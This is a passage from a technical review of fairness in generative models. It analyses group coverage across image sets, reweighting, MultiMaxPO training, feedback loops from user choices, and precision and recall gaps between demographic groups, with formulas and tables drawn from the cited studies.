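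Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, found that human choices between images in two large collections, HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, strongly favoured White people and were not neutral on gender. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that when a prompt names an occupation, reward models' scores correlate with the share of women who work in it. Many of these models learn from human choices. If users choose the way the models score, their choices shift the outputs differently for each prompt, and no single set of weights can cancel that shift.

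A designer could still try to compensate by counting how often each stratum appears among the images people keep, and showing more images from the strata they pass over. Suppose people are half as likely to pick a face from some group as any other face, and the group should make up 12.5% of the images kept. With four images per request, the generator would have to produce the group about 20% of the time. But this treats every such choice as a bias to correct, when some users want something else.

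### Why coverage is a better measure

A user who sharpens an old family photograph knows what the person looked like, so their choice among several outputs adds information that the generator lacks. Matching overall frequencies is then a poor test of fairness.

Suppose 10% of requests come from members of a group, but the generator produces faces from that group only 5% of the time. Suppose also that the photographs are too blurred to affect which group the generator produces, and that users pick a face from their own group whenever they can.

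| | One image | Four images, user picks |
|---|---|---|
| Group members who get a face from their group | 5% | 18.5% |
| Other users who get a face from theirs | 95% | almost 100% |
| Group's delivered frequency | 5% | 1.9% |
| Diversity loss Δ | 0.50 | 0.81 |

Everyone is better off with four images than with one, yet the diversity loss gets worse. With one image, most of the group's faces go to people outside the group, which improves the overall frequency but doesn't benefit anyone.

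A more useful measure here is coverage, the probability that a set of images contains at least one member of a given group. For *k* independent images and a group with share *p*, it is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Group's share *p* | 1 image | 4 images | 9 images | 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3.9% | 8.6% | 14.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 18.5% | 37.0% | 56.0% |
| 12.5% | 12.5% | 41.4% | 69.9% | 88.2% |
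| 20% | 20% | 59.0% | 86.6% | 97.2% |

Zameshina and colleagues use this formula to argue that generating several images is a simple way to reduce the harm from diversity loss. It requires no labels or strata, and it helps every group that the generator can produce. But a set of nine images will still usually miss a group with a 5% share.

### What reweighting can still do

Reweighting still works for the images that users see, and its guarantee fails only for the images they keep. If the program draws each image independently and applies the rejection rule to it, the strata appear among the displayed images at their target frequencies.

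Reweighting can improve coverage considerably. If it raises a group's share from 5% to 12.5%, a set of nine images contains at least one member of the group 70% of the time instead of 37%. It also raises the group's delivered share, even when users are biased. If users see four images and are half as likely to pick a face from the group as any other face, that share rises from 2.9% to 7.6%. This is well short of 12.5%, but the group gains by roughly the same factor as it would with one image per request.

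Reweighting increases coverage but saves almost no computation. If the strata match the group, raising the group's share from 5% to 12.5% takes 2.5 draws per image, or about 22 draws for a set of nine. Without reweighting, a service would have to generate 24 images to reach the same coverage, and the user would have to look through all of them instead of nine.

The benefit may be small when the strata don't match the group. In the earlier example with emotion features, the rise from 2.8% to 3.0% would increase coverage with nine images only from about 23% to 24%.

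### Images that compete for a place in the set

These calculations assume that the images are independent. Zameshina and colleagues hoped to do better by searching for a varied set. Their generator fits a face to a pixelated photograph by optimising several criteria, which it normally adds into one score. Multi-objective optimisation keeps the criteria separate. One image dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The images that no other image dominates form the Pareto front, and a selector picks a few of them to show the user.

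Rejection doesn't fit this process. Whether an image reaches the user depends on which other images the search has found, so a single image has no fixed frequency *p*′ of being produced. If the program discards an image, it would have to run the search again rather than draw another from the same distribution.

Pareto selection also tends to remove small groups. Suppose faces from the largest group score slightly higher on sharpness and realism. If a face from a small group scores 7 on both, it drops out as soon as the search finds a face that scores 8 and 7, which becomes more likely the longer the search runs. The small group can disappear from the Pareto front even though the generator still produces it. This wouldn't happen on average if scores were unrelated to group.

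The selector can cause a further loss. One common selector maximises the hypervolume, the volume of score space that the chosen images dominate. Zameshina and colleagues drew an artificial Pareto front on which the three images that maximise hypervolume leave out whole groups that a random choice might have included.

They then tested Pareto selection with a large search budget of 10,000. The criteria were a quality score, a realism score from the GAN's discriminator, and how close the latent vector was to typical ones. They compared one image from an ordinary search with 16 images from the Pareto front, and counted a group as present if at least one of the 16 belonged to it.

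Even by this generous count, the sets of 16 had a higher diversity loss than the single images in eight of 12 comparisons. In the worst case, the loss for sets was 118.7% of the loss for single images, with Δ rising from 0.70 to 0.83. At those values, a group that made up 10% of the original generator's output would appear in 3.0% of single optimised images but only 1.7% of sets of 16. If the 16 images were independent and each had the same 3.0% chance of showing the group, about 39% of sets would include it.

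Pareto selection helped in the other four comparisons, all of which used the CMA search. The ordinary search had removed nearly all the diversity in those cases, with a Δ of at least 0.969, and Pareto selection left 88% to 90% of that loss in place. The worst result came from picking 16 images at random from the front, but picking images that covered the front's visual range also failed with the two other search methods. The loss therefore seems to come mainly from the front itself rather than from how the selector samples it.

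Two smaller experiments tested sets of nine faces made from heavily pixelated photographs. The target was a Black person in one and an Asian woman in the other. Volunteers judged the results without knowing which method had made them. The table gives the percentage of sets with at least one face from the target group, averaged over five optimisers, with the range in brackets.

| How the nine faces were chosen | Black person | Asian woman |
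|---|---|---|
| Spread in image space | 50% (33–83) | 25% (5–38) |
| Independent runs | 41% (16–66) | 4% (0–11) |
| Spread in score space, smallest maximum distance | 33% (16–50) | 16% (0–38) |
| Spread in score space, smallest total squared distance | 32% (16–44), four optimisers | 13% (5–22) |

Spreading the set in image space means choosing nine images so that every image the search found looks similar to at least one of them. The last two methods do the same, but compare images by their scores on the criteria.

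Zameshina and colleagues conclude that independent runs and spread in image space work best, and that independent runs were the only method without counter-examples. Spread in image space did have the highest average in both experiments, but independent runs came second for the Black target and last for the Asian woman, where three of the five optimisers never produced a suitable face. Each result is also very uncertain. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/18, rounded down, which suggests about 18 sets per result. With so few sets, a true rate of 33% could easily show up as 22% or 44%.

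The GAN in these experiments is long out of date, but newer systems also generate images that depend on one another. *Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation* (2025) notes that users often see four to eight images per prompt and that independently generated ones tend to be redundant. Its method generates many candidates, discards weak ones before they are finished to save time, and selects a set that scores well on image quality and on differences between pairs. *Group Diffusion* (2025) describes a model that generates several images together, in which each part of an image can draw on the other images.

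For such sets, even a group's exact share doesn't determine its coverage. A group with a 20% share appears in 67% of five-image sets if the images are independent, in 100% if every set contains exactly one member of the group, and in 20% if all five images in a set always show the same group. A designer who uses one of these methods therefore has to measure coverage directly. Visual variety may not help much, since a set can vary in pose and background while showing only one group.

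### Training a model for coverage

Coverage can also be a training objective. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, introduce MultiMaxPO, which fine-tunes a text-to-image model to cover a list of groups. A classifier gives each image *x* a score *r*_d(*x*) between 0 and 1 for each group *d*. The objective takes the best score in the set for each group and adds these up:

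$$G_k=\sum_{d=1}^{D} w_d\,\max_{i\le k}\,r_d(x_i)$$

*D* is the number of groups, and *w*_d is the importance of group *d*, which was the same for all groups in the main experiments. The maximum must be taken before the sum. If each image's scores add up to 1, summing them first gives every image the same value, so there is nothing to learn.

In the simplest version, an image's credit for a group is how much the set's score for that group would drop without it. If two images score 0.9 and 0.8 for the same group, the better one gets 0.1 and the other gets nothing. If one image scores 0.6 for a group and all the others score 0.1, it gets 0.5. This encourages the model to fill gaps instead of repeating what the set already contains.

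Onoda and colleagues proved that equal shares maximise this objective when every image belongs to exactly one group and all groups have equal weight. If *q*_d is the share of group *d*, the expected number of groups in a set is

$$\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left[1-(1-q_d)^k\right]$$

Slightly increasing a group's share *q*_d raises the expected number of groups among *k* outputs by *k*(1 − *q*_d)^(*k*−1) per unit. When *k* is at least 2, this gain is larger for rarer groups, so the expected number is highest when all shares are equal. For example, nine images from a generator with shares of 60%, 20%, 10%, 6% and 4% contain 3.2 of the five groups on average, compared with 4.3 if the shares are equal. When *k* = 1, the number is always 1, whatever the shares.

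So the data's frequencies, which Zameshina and colleagues use as targets, are generally wrong for coverage. Equal shares may not be ideal either if some groups ask for images more often. Onoda and colleagues also derived the best shares for unequal weights, for which 1 − *q*_d is proportional to *w*_d^(−1/(*k*−1)) for every group with a positive share. In the earlier example, where 10% of requests came from the smaller group, that group's best share with four images is about 32%. Then 3.1% of users would find no face from their own group, compared with 6.6% if the generator matched the groups' shares of requests. The best shares approach equality as the number of images grows.

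They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 1,080 prompts for faces of unspecified people, then generated 16 images for each of 200 occupations. To measure overall balance, they used the Fairness Score

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_d |p_d-1/D|}{2(1-1/D)}$$

where *p*_d is a group's share of the images from all prompts combined. *F* is 1 when the shares are equal and 0 when every image shows the same group. The table gives results for five racial categories, as labelled by the classifier FairFace, which played no part in the training.

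| | Fairness Score | Sets of 16 with all five groups |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.494 | 9.0% |
| Training on each image's scores separately | 0.521 | 15.5% |
| Training on counts of each group | 0.561 | 16.7% |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.771 | 19.2% |
| Generator with equal shares | 1 | 86% |

The Fairness Score improved much more than coverage. In one training run, the share of images labelled White fell from 57% to 27%, and the share labelled Black rose from 3.4% to 8.4%. If every prompt had produced this run's overall shares, about 65% of sets would have included all five groups, but only 19% did, so the shares must differ a great deal between occupations. One occupation can produce mostly White faces and another mostly Asian ones, which makes the combined figures look balanced even though a user who prompts for either occupation gets little choice. MultiMaxPO does only slightly better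 than training on simple counts on the measure it is meant to improve.

The gains in overall balance also appeared under two other automatic evaluators, and image quality didn't fall. On a second model, FLUX.1-dev, the Fairness Score from FairFace rose from 0.387 to 0.581. But no human raters checked the results, and the CLIP classifier that supplied the training scores had mislabelled 212 of 500 White faces as Latino in a separate test. Some of the apparent gain for Latino faces could come from this error.

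The correction also depends on the prompts used in training. On FLUX.1-dev, the neutral prompts produced 91% women, while the occupation prompts produced 65% men. Training for gender balance on the neutral prompts left the occupation prompts at 65% men. Training on other occupations raised the Fairness Score for gender from 0.705 to 0.795. A global correction has the same weakness when contexts are skewed in opposite directions.

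MultiMaxPO needs a list of groups and a score for each, so it can't replace unsupervised reweighting. Onoda and colleagues suggest, as future work, learning the groups from data. Like rejection, their method also can't add a group that the model never generates.

### Quotas within a set

Even a balanced generator often produces unbalanced sets. Six independent images from a generator with equal shares of men and women include exactly three of each only 31% of the time. Rejection controls only the average make-up over many sets. When *Debias Anything* steers a batch, it uses a quota, which determines the make-up of every set.

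Buda, Primiero and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Worlds Branching Time Semantics for post-hoc Bias Mitigation in generative AI*, develop a formal logic for checking such sets as they grow. It can express whether a series of outputs is still balanced, how likely it is to end balanced, and how many outputs someone would have to remove to balance it. In their example, a model generates 12 pictures of engineers, nine of them men. The largest balanced subset has six pictures, because there are only three women, so the model generates two images for each one kept. The rejection rule would also need two per kept image on average, since the largest ratio of target to model frequency is 0.5/0.25, but it wouldn't guarantee three men and three women.

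The logic currently treats all continuations as equally likely. If the first four of six pictures show two men and two women, Buda and colleagues put the probability that the series ends balanced at 50%, because two of the four possible continuations work. With a generator that produces 75% men, the probability would be 37.5%. They plan to add weights that reflect how likely each continuation is.

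With a quota of two men and two women in every set of four, every user can pick the gender they prefer. Users' choices can then move the delivered share of women anywhere from 0% to 100%, compared with 6.25% to 93.75% when the images are generated independently. This makes overall frequencies harder to control, but someone restoring their own photograph needs to be able to choose.

A set of outputs can also be too small to include every group. Nine images can't include all ten combinations of five racial categories and two genders. Quotas over unlabelled strata have the same problem, because four features with two bins each make 16 strata. Fewer strata would fit in the set, but they might miss the groups that matter.

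Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization*, select images for a query without using labels or strata. They use a control set, a collection of visibly diverse pictures of people, so that the selection has similar diversity. On Google image results for 96 occupations, this made the selected images more diverse in gender and skin tone with little loss of accuracy. Their method chooses among existing images, but the same idea could work for generated candidates. As with the reference sets used in training, someone has to decide what the control set should contain.

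### When choices become training data

Users' choices can also affect models trained later. Midjourney offers four images per prompt, and users request a larger version of the one they like. Ferbach and colleagues note that these enlarged images went into JourneyDB, a public dataset. A model trained on it learns the frequencies among the images users chose rather than among all the images Midjourney generated.

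Small preferences can compound when each new model learns only from the images people kept. Suppose reweighting has raised a group's share to 12.5%, and users who see four images are half as likely to pick a face from that group as any other face. Without further reweighting, the group's share falls to 7.6%, then 4.5%, then 2.6% with successive models. Ferbach and colleagues proved that such a loop ends with only the highest-reward images that the first model could produce.

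Users' preferences can change the groups' shares even when they don't concern the group. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, simulated users preferred images that a classifier was confident about, regardless of what the images showed. The shares of the ten classes still diverged over repeated training, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When real images made up two-thirds of the training data, the shares stayed roughly equal. The theoretical bound on the drift is stricter, and with four images per choice it holds only if kept images make up less than a quarter of the training data.

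People's preferences may also shift towards what they see. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulate this in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. When users began with a preference for aeroplanes and the model trained only on images they had picked, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% within 20 rounds. When users began with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90% of the images in each round were real, all classes stayed close to equal shares from either starting point.

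Wei and colleagues also proved that enough real data always leads to the same final state. However, with preferences as strong as those in the experiment, the proof requires kept images to make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data, and the experiment used 10%. They acknowledge that this bound is conservative. The stability at 10% is an experimental result that the proof doesn't explain.

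The choice of real data can protect particular groups. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8% of the output. When half of the training data was real images with equal class shares, the four classes each ended with 5.9% to 7.7% of the output. When only a third was real but weighted towards those classes, they each ended with 8.4% to 11.3%. This form of reweighting during training worked even though users chose the rest of the data, but the designer had to name the four classes in advance.

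## What does matching group frequencies leave uncorrected?

Even if reweighting gives every group exactly its target share, the target may be unfair, and the generator may make worse images of some groups than of others.

### Which shares to aim for

Vérine and colleagues name the two usual targets. A model has *matching generative odds* if each group has the same share of the output as of the data. It has *equalized generative odds* if all groups have the same share of the output. Let π with superscript *P* be a group's share of the data, and π with superscript *Q* its share of the output. With a tolerance of δ, the two conditions are

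$$\text{matching: }\;\big|\pi^Q_a-\pi^P_a\big|\le\delta\qquad\qquad\text{equalized: }\;\big|\pi^Q_a-\pi^Q_{a'}\big|\le\delta$$

for every group *a* and every pair of groups *a* and *a*′.

Matching group frequencies leaves the imbalance in the training photographs uncorrected. If 5% of those photographs show Black people and only 2% of the output does, matching brings the output back to 5%. Zameshina and colleagues chose matching "for simplicity".

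Matching the training data's group frequencies can even make the output less equal. Teo and colleagues found that two GANs trained on celebrity photographs produced 64.2% and 65.6% women. Over a wider range of attributes, both GANs were less skewed than their training photographs. Wherever that is true, matching would increase the skew.

The best argument for matching is that it doesn't depend on how people define the groups. A model that reproduces the data's distribution generates every possible group as often as it appears in the data. Equal shares, however, depend on the grouping. Jalal and colleagues ask whether South Asians and East Asians should count as one group or two. Equal shares make half of the faces Asian if the groups are Asian and White, but two-thirds if the groups are South Asian, East Asian and White, so no model can give equal shares under both groupings.

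Jalal and colleagues further object to fixed racial categories because the race people identify with can differ from the race others see, and because studies that measured race in different ways have drawn different conclusions from the same data. They also worry about who chooses the categories, since such divisions have often harmed the minorities they were supposed to protect.

Equal shares can be justified because a dataset's proportions often reflect who was photographed or written about. Women are about half of humanity but only a quarter of the people in the Wikipedia biographies, and a model that matches this share repeats the editors' selection. Equal shares also give small groups better coverage when users choose from several images. But they can be as artificial as the data's shares: with five groups, a group that makes up 1% of the population would get 20% of the output. Matching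 population statistics is a compromise, although it also requires a list of groups.

A designer without labels can't aim for equal group shares at all, and can only choose which collection of images to copy.

### Right shares, worse images

Rejection changes how often a group appears but not what its images look like. If a generator's images of Black faces are blurry or lack variety, producing more of them won't fix either problem. Zameshina and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fix poor image quality within a class, and they leave diversity within a class to later work.

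Poor generated images can do harm when they are used as training data. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a widely proposed remedy for imbalanced medical data, adding synthetic scans of underrepresented patients when training a diagnostic classifier. If the synthetic scans are less faithful for one group of patients, the classifier learns inaccurate features for the people the balancing was meant to help.

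Vérine and colleagues therefore propose a different condition, *equalized generative treatment*. Let *P*ₐ be the distribution of real examples from group *a*, and *Q*ₐ the distribution of generated ones. The condition is that the distance between the two is about the same for every group:

$$\big|D_f(P_a\Vert Q_a)-D_f(P_{a'}\Vert Q_{a'})\big|\le\delta$$

*D*_f is an *f*-divergence, from the same family of distance measures as in the result on rejection with a limited budget.

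They proved that correct shares don't guarantee equal treatment. When the shares match, the overall divergence is an average of the groups' divergences, weighted by their shares:

$$D_f(P\Vert Q)=\sum_a \pi_a\,D_f(P_a\Vert Q_a)$$

Even when group frequencies match, the average divergence can hide large differences between groups. Suppose two groups have equal shares and the overall divergence is ε. For any γ smaller than ε, one can construct a model that matches these shares but has a divergence of ε + γ/2 for one group and ε − γ/2 for the other. The average is still ε, but the first group's divergence is γ higher than the second's. The theorem extends this to any number of equally sized groups. As stated, it also covers models whose overall divergence is close to the maximum, where it can fail because the worse-off group's divergence would have to exceed that maximum. This problem doesn't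 affect reasonably good models.

By the same formula, a group's divergence can be at most 1/π times the average, where π is the group's share of the output. This limit is twice the average for a group with half of the output and 20 times the average for a group with 5%, so a good overall score guarantees less about small groups.

Vérine and colleagues illustrate the theorem with single numbers instead of images. One group consists of negative numbers clustered around −0.5, the other of positive numbers clustered around 0.5, and each makes up half of the data. The model is a single bell curve, rescaled on each side of zero so that each side holds half of the total probability. They compare curves that all have an overall divergence of 1. One of these has a divergence of about 1 for each group. Two others have a divergence of 0.02 for one group and 1.98 for the other. A curve centred near one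 group's peak can fit that group well, while only the curve's tail, scaled up to half of the total, covers the other group.

### Gaps in precision and recall

Vérine and colleagues test real models with two metrics. *Precision*, which measures realism, is the share of generated examples that fall within the range of real ones. *Recall*, which measures variety, is the share of real examples that fall within the range of generated ones. A model that keeps generating the same few convincing faces has high precision and low recall.

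The first experiment shows how much an overall score can hide. It used generated faces with the right share of each gender, damaged in two ways. The first set had mild noise and some duplicated images for both genders. The second had strong noise and duplicated images for men only.

| | Overall precision | Overall recall | Precision, men / women | Recall, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both genders damaged | 79.1 | 60.0 | 74.0 / 71.9 | 48.0 / 45.0 |
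| Only men damaged | 77.1 | 60.3 | 66.5 / 95.9 | 1.5 / 91.2 |

The overall scores are nearly the same, but in the second set the men have lost almost all their variety.

The gaps are much smaller in undamaged output from a good face generator. The paper reports gaps between men and women of up to 3.2 points in precision and 7.7 in recall for two versions of a diffusion model, VP and VE, but its detailed results show that these gaps come from models given gender as an input. When the shares of men and women were set by rejecting samples instead, the largest gaps were 2.2 points in precision and 4.5 in recall.

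The gaps for biographies were far larger, at up to 25.37 points in precision and 15.06 in recall, both with the 3-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.2. Its precision was 53.1 for men and 78.4 for women, and its recall was 87.4 for men and 72.3 for women. So its biographies of women were more often realistic but covered less of the variety in women's real biographies. It is unclear whether rejection set the group shares here, but this should matter little for quality within each group.

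Vérine and colleagues suggest that minorities tend to get higher precision and majorities higher recall. That fits the biographies but not the faces, where women are 56% of the dataset and again have the higher precision and lower recall. Some of the gap may also come from the measures themselves. Scoring one half of the real biographies against the other half would show how much, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

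### Training for the worst-served group

One remedy is to reweight the training loss by group, as in the earlier methods. Another is min-max training, which tries to make the worst-served group's divergence as small as possible:

$$\min_Q\,\max_a\,D_f(P_a\Vert Q_a)$$

At each step, the training program trains on the group with the highest average loss. It keeps a running average for each group because a single batch may contain few of that group's members. For diffusion models, the program picks the group separately at each noise level, since different groups can have the highest loss at different levels.

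The table shows results for the VP face model when its output matches the gender shares in the data. The last column gives the difference between the genders in the sum of precision and recall.

| | Precision, men / women | Recall, men / women | Gap in precision plus recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.2 / 97.2 | 91.7 / 87.5 | 2.2 |
| Reweighted loss | 94.9 / 96.7 | 92.2 / 89.8 | 0.6 |
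| Min-max | 96.8 / 96.7 | 86.6 / 86.4 | 0.3 |

With the reweighted loss, precision is still about two points higher for women, and recall is about two points higher for men. Min-max nearly closes both gaps. The last column understates this difference between the two methods because opposite gaps cancel.

Min-max narrowed the recall gap by lowering recall for men, the higher of the two at the start, from 91.7 to 86.6. Women did not benefit, since their recall and precision also fell slightly, although Vérine and colleagues describe such results as redistributing errors between groups. Reweighting raised women's recall by 2.3 points, lowered their precision by 0.5 and left men's scores about the same. Anyone who cares more about the results for women than about the gap would choose reweighting for this model.

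For VE, min-max worked better. When the target was the data's shares, it raised recall from 87.8 to 89.5 for men and from 83.4 to 88.4 for women, with little change in precision. But when the target was equal shares, it widened the precision gap from 0.4 to 2.0 points, so the paper's claim that min-max systematically reduces disparities is too strong. On both versions, FID also got worse for both genders.

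The remedies narrowed the gaps less for biographies. For the Llama model with the largest gaps, the precision and recall gaps totaled 40.4 points at the start, 35.2 with reweighting and 35.1 with min-max. Min-max did better than reweighting on three of four language models, but never by much more than three points.

It may be possible to close gaps between groups without making any group worse off. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) describes a method for medical image classifiers that trains a shared model and a specialised model for each group, then chooses between them so that no group does worse than with the shared model. The same approach could in principle work for generators, but it would require training several models.

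### Quality without labels

Both remedies need group labels during training, reweighting to assign weights and min-max to compute each group's loss. An unlabelled version would have to infer the groups, perhaps as strata or clusters, and apply min-max to those.

Min-max training over strata could easily miss a small group with a high loss. Suppose a target group makes up 5% of a stratum and has a loss of 2, while everyone else in the stratum has a loss of 1. The stratum's average loss is 1.05, so min-max training would probably concentrate on another stratum. Training on the individual images with the highest loss would avoid strata, but it would also favour corrupted photographs, as with the Self-Diagnosing GAN.

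*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) describes a classifier training method that learns its own groups instead of using group labels. Its theorem bounds how far the result can fall short of training with the true groups, based on how much the learned groups differ from the true ones. A similar result for generators would be useful, but a designer would need labels to find out how closely the learned groups matched the true ones.

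Even with labels, reweighting the loss can't help a group that the data doesn't contain. In the chest X-rays that Ibrahim and colleagues used, the rarest combinations of age, sex and race had 47 to 92 training images each, and many had no examples of a given rare disease. Their model, CompDiff, needs labels for all three attributes. It learns each attribute separately and then combines them, so it can generate combinations it wasn't trained on. The researchers removed 16 combinations from the training data, eight at a time. For all 16, CompDiff's images were on average closer to real ones than images from a model with a reweighted loss or from one that put the demographics in the prompt.

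### Errors in measuring the shares

Even the shares themselves are uncertain, because a classifier usually has to count the groups. Teo and colleagues give a formula for the error. If a group's true share is *p*, and the classifier recognises a fraction α₀ of its members and a fraction α₁ of everyone else correctly, the measured share is on average

$$\hat p=p\,\alpha_0+(1-p)(1-\alpha_1)$$

Solving for *p* gives a correction:

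$$p=\frac{\hat p-(1-\alpha_1)}{\alpha_0-(1-\alpha_1)}$$

One classifier recognised 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men. It estimated that 61.0% of the people in StyleGAN2's images were women. Correcting for the classifier's error rates raised this estimate to 63.8%, close to the 64.2% that human labellers found.

The correction is much less reliable for rare groups. Suppose a classifier labels 4.64% of generated faces as members of a group and recognises 95% of the actual members. The corrected share is 3.9% if the classifier mistakes 1% of other faces for members, but 1.8% if it mistakes 3%. A designer would have to know this error rate on generated faces to within a fraction of a percentage point, but Teo and colleagues estimated it on real photographs.

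Small groups also make quality hard to measure. FID tends to be too high when it is computed from few images, and Ibrahim and colleagues could not tell the methods apart for the combinations with the fewest test images.

A measurement may be correct at only one setting of the generator. Kim and colleagues split a group's total error into the error at a reference guidance setting and the change from moving away from it. They found that this change persists in models that others had already debiased, so those models drift from their targets when users adjust the guidance. Rejection has the same weakness, because keep probabilities estimated at one guidance setting will be wrong at another.

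All this makes studies hard to compare, as Vladimirova and colleagues show with a single language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They asked it to write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four kinds of text and counted how often the answers contained stereotyped words. For the worst-affected group, the rate was 23% in stories but 4% in personnel memos. An auditor with a 5% threshold would have flagged all four groups using stories and none using memos. When the same prompts were repeated with different random seeds, the worst rate ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%.

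One proposal is for developers and researchers to publish a "Fairness Card" with any claim of improved fairness. The card would list the groups, prompts, sampling settings and classifiers behind the claim. Its proponents concede that someone could still choose prompts that make a model look fairer, and that a card doesn't settle which groups or harms should count. For unsupervised reweighting, the card would also need to identify the collection that supplied the target frequencies.
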